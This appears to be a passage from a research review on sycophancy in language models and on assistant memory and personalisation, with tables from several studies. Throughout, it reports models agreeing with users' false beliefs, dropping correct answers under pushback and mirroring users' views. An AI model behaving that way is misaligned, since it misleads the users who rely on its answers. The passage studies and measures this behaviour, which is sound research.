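Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that initially almost never agrees with the mistake will change little.

The table applies this to invented scores. In the last two rows, every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4.

| Scores | β | Agree before training | Agree after training |
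|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing 1, correcting 0 | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Agreeing 1, correcting 0 | 1 | 1% | 2.7% |
| Correcting 1, agreeing usually 0 but sometimes 4 | 4 | 20% | 19% |
| Correcting 1, agreeing usually 0 but sometimes 4 | 1 | 20% | 37% |

In the last two rows, corrections score higher on average (1 against 0.4). Gentle training makes the model slightly more honest, but stronger training nearly doubles how often it agrees, because the few very high-scoring answers then have the most influence. A developer who compared only average scores would expect both runs to help.

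When training changes a model only slightly, the reward model's average scores determine whether the model shifts towards agreeing with users or correcting them, and those scores depend on the raters. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting. If the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer are positive when averaged over all pairs, and the reward model fits their choices, it will favour agreement on average. This average can be negative even if raters favour agreement on most pairs. For example, it is slightly negative if they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten but only 1% of the time on the tenth.

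Shapira and colleagues tested how common this problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used a reward model to pick the best of several ordinary answers. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others. So Meta's approach of ranking candidates limits how far a bias can spread but doesn't remove it.

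Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, since someone with a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They didn't test this, but users who give a thumbs up or down are nearly always rating answers to their own questions. A paid rater who knows the capital of Australia would not have this reason to prefer a wrong answer about it.

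They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The correction is 1 point in the first row of the table. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and the correction only brings agreement back to where it was before this stage of training.

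### How much sycophancy is there already?

The starting level of sycophancy may be high. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training: pre-training on general text, fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences. Their three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, agrees with the user's stated opinion, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. All figures are percentages, with higher values meaning more sycophancy.

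| Test | Model | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
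| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy about opinions and advice was already there after fine-tuning. The largest later rise, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final round of training on tasks with checkable answers.

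In another test, the models judged pairs of posts that described the same personal dispute from opposite sides. After fine-tuning, Tülu 3 told both parties they weren't at fault in 97.5% of the pairs. Training on preferences raised that to 99.4%, but the same stage lowered SmolLM3's figure from 71.0% to 47.0%.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This evidence is weaker than the test scores. For OLMo 3, the three highest-scoring datasets were maths and Python exercises, which seem unlikely to teach flattery. The researchers note that high-scoring examples tend to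 contain people's names and cheerful words such as "glad", so the measure may itself be responding to distractors.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues show that training on preferences can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward model and the starting model, and a rise in four cases out of nine is consistent with that. Using their measure, Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in all three models' data were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Their results do contradict the common belief that most sycophancy comes from training on preferences, at least for these models.

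These results provide much less evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. None of the listed preference datasets records users' ratings from a live product, and language models did the judging in one of OLMo 3's datasets. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. More capable models that had been trained on preferences wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy that appears during fine-tuning may have started with human ratings of another model's answers.

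### Learning from what users write back

A reply such as "Could you provide more details?" shows what was wrong with a response, which a thumbs-down does not. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such replies in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users retried the same request with some feedback in about 26.5% of their messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

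One method has a small Llama model rewrite an unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback, then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Training also includes a summary of the user's past conversations. On new conversations, a language model judged whether the user would prefer the trained model's answer or ChatGPT's original one.

| Version of the model | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
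|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |

Ten human judges preferred the model trained with feedback to the original 72.6% of the time. But the table shows that users' feedback accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The rest came from training on rewritten answers of any kind. The method also depends on a reward model to discard bad rewrites and low-quality conversations. Without this filter, the gain was only 2.5 points.

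With the same amount of data, training on 1,268 users gave better results than training on ten users with many conversations each. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong, without correcting it. Training on rewrites of those solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This feedback relied on errors that human experts had already marked, so it was far more reliable than what real users write.

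Other results are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports broader gains from WildChat without a reward model. Its method trains the model to move from its original answer towards the one it would have written had it already seen the user's next message. This improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without making other abilities worse.

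Written feedback can still teach sycophancy, because people also "correct" answers that were right. If someone replies "No, it's Sydney" to a right answer, rewriting it to match is the failure that the pushback test measures. Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if their reward model scores it below the original, which should catch some of these cases. But the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured the user's mistake on about a third of such questions. Jin's team measured how well their models followed instructions and suited each user, and a model that agreed with users' mistakes could do well on both.

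## Assistants that remember their users

Besides training on users' messages, developers can give an assistant a memory, which adds a user's past messages, or notes on them, before each new question. The model then has to work out which parts are relevant to that question.

### From old chats to a new prompt

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into three steps. In *extraction*, a language model reads a conversation and writes short notes, such as "the user is vegetarian". In *retrieval*, the system searches for notes that seem relevant to a new question. In *insertion*, it adds them to the prompt, usually as a list above the question. Commercial systems differ mainly in what they store. Mem0 keeps plain sentences, Zep links them in a graph, and MemOS adds information such as the period a note applies to.

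Consumer chatbots often don't use retrieval. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked system prompts suggesting that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually start each conversation with a fixed set of notes. The vegetarian note is then present whether the user asks about dinner, where it is a causal feature, or about tax, where it is a distractor.

### Two weeks of chats from 38 students

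*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Their conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens per student. The researchers then gave several models new tasks, with and without these conversations in the prompt.

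Their first measure, *agreement sycophancy*, used ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all ten posters to be at fault. The team reworded the posts so that any student could plausibly have written them, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. A language model judged the answers, and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

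The models answered with no context, with a student's own chats, or with a *memory profile* that a model distilled from those chats. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | With the student's chats | With the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
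| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models without a profile, but with one its sycophancy rate rose to about 75%. A profile contains less information than the chats it summarises, yet it affected three of the models much more than the chats did. This may be because the prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student.

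They also tested artificial conversations, made by joining ChatGPT-written exchanges about facts and writing tasks until they were as long as a student's chats. Agreement still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For these models, much of the effect of a student's chats may come from having any long conversation in the prompt. The Llama figures are less reliable because the team had to exclude the 55% of artificial contexts and 38% of real ones for which the model produced gibberish.

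The second measure, *perspective sycophancy*, is how closely an answer reflects the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes. Students rated from 1 to 4 how similar each explanation was to their own politics. Adding a student's chats made no significant difference on average.

The models had also guessed each student's politics from the chats. 45% of students rated Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate, and 71% said the same of GPT 4.1 Mini's. Unlike flattery, mirroring a user's views requires the model to infer them, and the explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when the guess was very accurate than when the model couldn't infer any.

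### When mirroring is a failure

A request for an example of a healthcare policy has many good answers, and the person asking may be glad to get one they'd support. Jain and colleagues accept that some mirroring may help in personal advice, but consider it inappropriate in political discussion, where it can reinforce polarisation. Their ratings measure similarity whether or not the student wanted it.

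In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), how an assistant should use a memory depends on what the question requires. If the question is factual, the assistant should ignore the user's tastes, so a user's fondness for a city shouldn't affect the answer to which city is the capital. If a memory applies only to some situations, the assistant should use it only in those, so a taste for concise writing shouldn't shorten a team report with detailed requirements. The assistant should trust evidence over memory and replace older preferences with newer ones. In recommendations and matters of taste, it should use what it knows about the user.

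One of their examples is less clear than the others. They say a user's favourite laptop shouldn't outrank a model with better specifications. That is right if the user asks which machine is faster, but familiarity is a fair reason to buy a laptop.

In one test on factual questions, adding a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the user having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether an assistant will agree that it remembers something the user never told it.

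Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 400 cases where memory should have no influence. The median model let an irrelevant memory affect its answer in 53% of the cases that tested for this, and deferred to the user's stored beliefs or traits in 97% of the others. Everyday rates are probably much lower, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail. They added 100 questions where memory does help, so that a model couldn't pass by ignoring all memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the 400 cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

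### What the notes leave out

Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark called MIST to find out which step of a memory system causes the trouble. They took 598 questions about science, medicine and morals. For each one, a simulated user expressed a misconception in a short chat with an assistant, and the model later had to answer the question itself. The team measured sycophancy as the share of questions that a model gets right with no context but then switches to the answer the misconception favours. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

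| Context for the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier chat in full | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Each moral question had two options, and people strongly agree on which is right. With Mem0's notes, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Mem0 added the least text of the three systems, an average of 47 tokens per moral question, so the amount of added text can't explain the drop.

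The researchers mainly blame extraction, the step in which a memory system takes notes on a conversation. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, a system that records only what the user says will store the belief without the correction. The experiments support this account. When the simulated assistant pushed back instead of supporting the user, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, whose notes seem to retain some of what the assistant says. With Mem0, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, but it dropped to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction.

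How the prompt presents the material also affects sycophancy. With the full chat in a minimal prompt, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 12.6%. It rose to 21.4% when the team put the same chat into the prompt they used for memories. For extracted notes, the same change raised the rate from 27.7% to 31.2%. This fits the suspicion that the instructions around a profile contributed to the students' results.

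The team then tried three changes to Mem0, and checked that each version could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With notes on the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| With prose summaries in place of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

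The summaries were about as short as the notes, so they did better because of what they kept. Neither of the two best versions is ready for use. The summaries cannot account for a user who changes their mind, and the version with the assistant's messages often recorded the correction as part of the user's belief.

Ignoring what users say would also have a downside. When the simulated user held the correct view, notes from Mem0 and MemOS fixed about 87% of the moral answers that the model had first got wrong, although it had got few wrong.

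### Whose profile it is

A user profile might make a model agree with the user more because it describes that particular user, or because any description of a person has that effect. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

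They first applied this definition to three sets of human preference data. In the set with the largest gap, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This is further evidence that training from human preferences is not the main cause of sycophancy.

In one study, personalisation had the largest effect measured in a finished assistant. The study gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if from an invented user seeking the model's agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the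 match between the profile and the message.

Conversations had a different effect from profiles. Adding about 32,000 tokens of an invented user's chats raised inappropriate agreement by roughly 2 points, even when the chats belonged to a different invented user. Technical questions and answers of the same length lowered it by 1.45 points. In the students' study, by contrast, conversations not tied to any user raised agreement. The two studies used different filler text, models and definitions of sycophancy, any of which could explain the conflict.

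The user's manner had more effect than the profile. Without personalisation, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message signalled that the user didn't want disagreement, and 14.0% of the time when it signalled openness to it.

A model that is largely unaffected by one kind of context may still be affected by another. Profiles had little effect on GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus in these two studies. In the MIST tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of sycophancy on moral questions was 1.6% with the full chat and 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

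### Preferences that people only hint at

People want assistants to remember them so they don't have to repeat themselves. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Some users stated a preference directly or mentioned it while discussing something else. Others only hinted at it, for example by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the hardest version, the evidence was spread over several chats. One user, for example, was willing to try the gym in the first chat, couldn't stick to it in the second, and was enjoying a dance class in the third.

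The hints contained enough information to infer users' preferences. Given only the relevant chats, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered 95–97% of true-or-false questions about hinted preferences, compared with 55% when it saw no chat. The hints were harder to use in a long history. GPT-5's scores for open-ended answers fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. For histories of the same length, its scores were lower when more of the irrelevant chat came after the hint.

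Notes can help here. A smaller test with a 142,000-token history compared Mem0 with a search that retrieved the five past exchanges most similar to the question. The scores, from 1 to 5, show how far the answers took the preference into account.

| How the user expressed the preference | Five similar exchanges | Mem0's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Hint in a turn of phrase | 3.89 | 4.22 |
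| Experiences spread over several chats | 3.70 | 4.29 |

The dance-class user never says anything that closely resembles a later question about exercise, so a search for similar text may miss the evidence, while a note can combine the three chats into one sentence. But Mem0 also did the most harm on moral questions. A note that reduces a conversation to a claim about the user preserves their mistakes as reliably as their tastes.

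Models scored lower when they had to extend a preference to a new area. One invented user liked street food and artist-run guesthouses, and the researchers considered it reasonable to infer a taste for independent films. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences helped on such questions.

#### Inferring interests from shopping

*BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) built memories from shopping records, which contain no statements from users. The records covered over three years of browsing and buying by 1,194 users of Taobao, Alibaba's online store. A model received each memory and a list of product categories, and had to pick those the user would show real interest in next. A quarter of the listed categories were correct, so guessing would find 25% of them.

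One test covered familiar interests, and the other covered new categories in areas the user had rarely or never visited. The table shows the share of correct categories found when the same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the memories and made the choices. (The first two rows need no model to write them.)

| Memory | Familiar interests | New interests |
|---|---|---|
| Recent raw history | 64.7% | 42.6% |
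| Categories ranked by frequency and recency | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| BehaviorMem | 61.2% | 44.3% |

BehaviorMem stores facts about what the user did and inferences about who they are, such as age group or family situation. It beat the other systems that use a language model to write memories, but a plain count of categories did better on familiar interests and nearly as well on new ones. Removing the inferences lowered BehaviorMem's score on new interests by only 1.1 points. When a stronger model made the choices, raw history about matched BehaviorMem on new interests (48.4% against 48.3%) and was further ahead on familiar ones.

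The results were better on Amazon reviews. With memories from three product areas, BehaviorMem placed the right item from a fourth area in its top ten 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.3% for raw history. But raw history better predicted the ratings people gave. BehaviorMem's clearest advantage is its size, about 2,000 tokens per user compared with 7,300 for raw history in the Taobao tests.

#### Learning from requests for changes

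Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn users' requests for revisions, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", into a memory that contains no words. For each past conversation, they record the model's internal activity during its first answer and during a revised one, and subtract the first from the second. The average of these differences gives a direction for that user, which they add to the model's activity when it answers a new question:

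new activity = usual activity + α × average of (revised answer − first answer)

α sets the strength. Changes specific to one conversation should mostly cancel out in the average, while changes the user asks for repeatedly should remain.

The team first checked that such a direction can represent a user's preference. They used a benchmark in which the user expresses a preference before a long stretch of unrelated dialogue. Qwen3-8B chose the answer that fitted the preference 83.6% of the time with the method and 78.4% without it. When the model wrote its own answers, the figures were 76.4% and 68.8%.

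They then tested the method on new topics with 40 simulated users, each with 60 conversations. A language model playing the user compared pairs of answers, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's average rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

Much of this gain may not be specific to the user. For five of the users, the researchers tried directions taken from other people, and each user's own direction was only 32 to 72 points better. Most people who ask for revisions may want similar things, such as a more specific answer.

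Like training on users' replies, this method can reinforce sycophancy, a risk that *UPSHIFT* acknowledges. If someone often tells the assistant to stop disagreeing, the average will include that request along with the ones for shorter answers. A user could find and delete a written note recording the request, but they can't read a direction in a model's internal activity.

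## Lottery choices against written instructions

Assistants with a memory learn from both what users do and what they say, so it's hard to tell how much each source contributes. Ellis and Huang (2026) separated the two in an experiment with lotteries, meaning gambles with known prizes and odds. Each of 267 participants made 13 choices between two lotteries, wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. The agent's decisions helped determine participants' pay, so they had a reason to write a good instruction. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had to predict the new choices. One version saw only the first 13 choices, and another saw only the instruction.

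### What people chose between

Two of the first 13 pairs were easy, because one lottery was clearly better. Five were hard. Ellis and Huang took four of the hard pairs, including the one below, from Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015). Each lottery has four equally likely outcomes, and the prizes are in tokens.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Average |
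|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 77 | 47.75 |
| Lottery 2 | 16 | 16 | 94 | 94 | 55 |

Lottery 2 pays more on average, but half the time it pays only 16 tokens. Someone told to maximise the average prize would pick lottery 2, and someone told to play it safe would pick lottery 1. The instruction "Give me the highest chance of a good prize" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether 38 tokens is a good prize.

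The other six pairs tested for a family of inconsistencies known as the Allais paradox. Suppose someone chooses between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, and later between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. (The odds match one set in the experiment, but the amounts are invented.) Many people take the certain $3 the first time and the 20% chance of $4 the second time. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so a person who multiplies the value of each prize by its probability would choose the same way both times.

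The new choices used different odds for these pairs, with a 95% chance in place of the certain prize, so the agent couldn't just repeat an earlier answer.

### A gap of three points

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
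| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent predicted more accurately from people's lottery choices than from their written instructions. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small: less than half an extra correct prediction per person, out of 13. The agent could get 65% right just by knowing what people in general choose. Written instructions raised that by six percentage points, and lottery choices raised it by nine.

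On average, any two of the hard pairs, or two of the Allais pairs, made the agent as accurate as the written instruction did, so it didn't need all 13 choices. Two easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%, since nearly everyone answers those the same way.

The economic model describes each person's attitude to risk with a single parameter and allows for some random error. It did about as well as Claude, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. So Claude seems to have used the choices well, but the model's success shows that the task was simple.

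To find out why the instructions did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude write an instruction for each person from the same 13 choices. These instructions predicted the new choices almost as well as the choices themselves, so a written instruction can convey the information. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. People wrote 239 characters on average, roughly 40 words, and Claude wrote 1,546. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude tended to use "expected" and "value".

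A short instruction could also mean the person didn't try very hard. The gap was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, which Ellis and Huang say could reflect either ability or willingness to write informatively. Having an AI write the instruction didn't guarantee an improvement. When they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it got only 71% right using instructions it had written itself, compared with 74% using Claude's.

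No method could have reached 100%, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students the same questions three times, spread through a long session, and 90% of them changed their answer to at least one. On a typical hard pair, about 46% of students were inconsistent. Each of them gave one answer that differed from the other two, so even an observer who knew everyone's more frequent answer would be wrong about 15% of the time. That suggests a ceiling of around 85% for hard pairs. Ellis and Huang's agent got 69% on hard pairs from choices and 66% from instructions.

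Much of this inconsistency seems deliberate. When the students knew they would face each question three times in a row, 71% still varied their answers, and most of those said they did so on purpose, typically to spread their risk. An agent that always picked their favourite lottery would not be doing what these students wanted.

### Who should write instructions?

Lottery choices predicted better than written instructions for 46% of people, instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The number of Allais-type inconsistencies in a person's first 13 choices, which ranged from zero to four, best separated the first two groups. The figures below come from the straight-line fit that Ellis and Huang report.

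| Inconsistencies | Correct from instruction | Correct from choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 61% | 68% |

People with no inconsistencies could have used either method. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still affect every choice. A person who weighs prizes by their probabilities only has to explain how much they dislike risk, but someone who treats certainty as special has to explain that as well.

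People couldn't tell which method suited them. Ellis and Huang let them pick the agent that would decide for them, and among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, so the problem was their beliefs about the agents.

#### When the two sources disagree

The two versions of the agent made different predictions in 25% of cases. Each prediction has only two possible answers, so exactly one version was right in each of these cases. The 3.4-point gap in overall accuracy therefore means that the version based on the choices was right in about 57% of them, and the version based on the instruction in about 43%.

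Ellis and Huang also tested an agent that received both sources. With Claude as the model, the agent followed the instruction, the slightly less accurate source, in 67% of conflicts. With GPT-5.4, it followed the instruction in 49% of that model's own conflicts. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to Anthropic's training, which relies on written principles that prioritize a user's stated goals. They didn't test this explanation, and the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

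### What the later choices can't show

In this experiment, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person chose later. Suppose someone thinks they are too cautious, tells the agent to always pick the option with the higher average payoff, and then picks the safer options in the new choices out of habit. An agent that followed the instruction would score badly, even if the person would have preferred its decisions to their own.

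The standard also favours choices because the evidence and the test take the same form. If a person consistently misreads the lottery table in the same way, the misreading helps the agent that learns from choices and hurts the one that reads the instruction.

The argument matters most for the people in the bottom row of the table. If the Allais pattern reflects a real taste for certainty, their choices captured something they couldn't put into words. If the pattern is a mistake they would correct on reflection, like Alice's procrastination, the agent that learned from choices was just better at reproducing the mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that judging an agent becomes harder when stated and revealed preferences diverge. They could have shown each person the three or so decisions on which their two agents disagreed and asked which ones they would keep.

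Lotteries are also an unusually favourable case for learning from people's choices, because everything relevant is on the screen as a few prizes and probabilities. Films, jobs and apologies differ in far more ways, so two choices between films reveal much less about a person's reasons.

### Correcting what a model infers

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see and correct what a model infers from their choices. One example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. An observer would guess that the student likes small classes, not names near the start of the alphabet. Nothing in a standard preference model makes either explanation more likely.

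Their method uses a language model's common sense to narrow the explanations down.

1. The language model reads 100 pairs of options, such as two films, and lists reasons someone might have for choosing each one.
2. It condenses the reasons into ten dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, humour and action. For moral dilemmas, they include privacy and social harmony.
3. It compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and the researchers turn its verdicts into scores.
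4. A second model represents each option as a list of 4,096 numbers. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in that space that best matches the scores.

The preference model then has to learn only ten weights for each person, one per dimension. After each choice, the program displayed its inferences about the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". People in one condition could affirm or remove each inference, and people in another could change its level on a five-point scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

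The program averages these responses into a profile, θ̄, and chooses the weights θ that minimise

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ − θ̄|²

The second term keeps the weights small, and μ sets how far the person's corrections can move the weights from the values inferred from the choices alone.

#### Two experiments with 20 choices each

In the first experiment, 450 people judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the second, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by hiding one of a person's choices, fitting the model to the others, and predicting the hidden one. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. "Tuned" settings, such as μ, were chosen afterwards using other participants' data. "Live" settings are those the program used during the experiment.

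| Change to the model | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Adding inferences that people affirmed or removed | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Adding levels that people could change | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The biggest gain came before anyone made any corrections. The named dimensions covered only about 15% of the variation between options. The ten directions that cover the most variation (about 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films) predicted no better, so the choice of features mattered more than how much detail they retained. But these comparisons don't include a model that uses all 4,096 numbers, so they don't show that discarding detail improved predictions.

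Corrections helped less reliably. With the live settings, the only statistically significant gain came from affirming and removing inferences about dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the program had generally given the corrections too much weight, and they recommend a small pilot study to set μ in each new domain. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and the benefit faded as it saw more. The level the program preselected may also have influenced people, because they could keep it by doing nothing.

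People preferred the corrected models more consistently than the corrections improved accuracy. Shown two profiles of themselves, they preferred the one that used their corrections, about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas. But the film profiles used the live settings, with which corrections had no measurable effect on accuracy. A profile may look right to someone because they have just edited it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), in which people helped refine an agent that could represent them in household energy decisions, also raises the concern that participation may lead to overtrust. Ellis and Huang's participants misjudged their agents too, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a model has understood them.

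### Asking questions

Someone writing an instruction has to think of everything that matters on their own, but a model could help by asking questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader describing their taste in news. Without prompting, the reader writes that they like science, especially AI and space, and dislike finance. When asked about hobbies, they mention that they play tennis and read a lot about it. A recommender with only the first description would have had no reason to show them an article about Serena Williams's serve.

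Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 388 participants. Each person spent five minutes conveying their preferences by one of several methods. Some wrote a description. Others answered questions from the model, which were either open-ended, yes-or-no, or about an example it had made up, such as an article on fusion cuisine. In the news task, two further groups labelled real articles by whether they would like them. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

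The tasks were to predict which of 16 articles a person would like, in which of 28 situations they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid. In the article and email tasks, open-ended questions gave better predictions than every method that didn't use model-written questions. In the bread task, they did about as well as a written description. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

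The news result probably differs from Ellis and Huang's because labelling an article reveals less than choosing between lotteries. Both are forms of choice, but the labels worked less well than words, even though they matched the form of the test. A person's choice between two lotteries reveals a lot about their attitude to risk, which is most of what the agent needs to know. A thumbs-up for a tennis article doesn't show whether the reader follows the professional tour or wants to improve their own serve, while one question can settle it. Nobody has yet tried questions on the lottery task, where they might also help people who write only 40 words.

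These results are limited because each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, and because the main score rewarded gathering information quickly as well as gathering a lot of it.

#### Better questions, longer interviews

GPT-4 received only a prompt telling it to ask informative questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model to ask better ones. The model questioned a simulated user whose preferences were hidden from it. A second model, given those preferences, wrote a good answer to the user's request, and training reinforced the questions that made this answer more likely. After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. However, simulated users can always state their preferences when asked, which Ellis and Huang's participants found hard to do.

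More recent systems hold whole interviews. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), one agent asks people about their taste in images while another analyses the answers and suggests what to explore next. As the title indicates, the system judged individual taste better than humans did.

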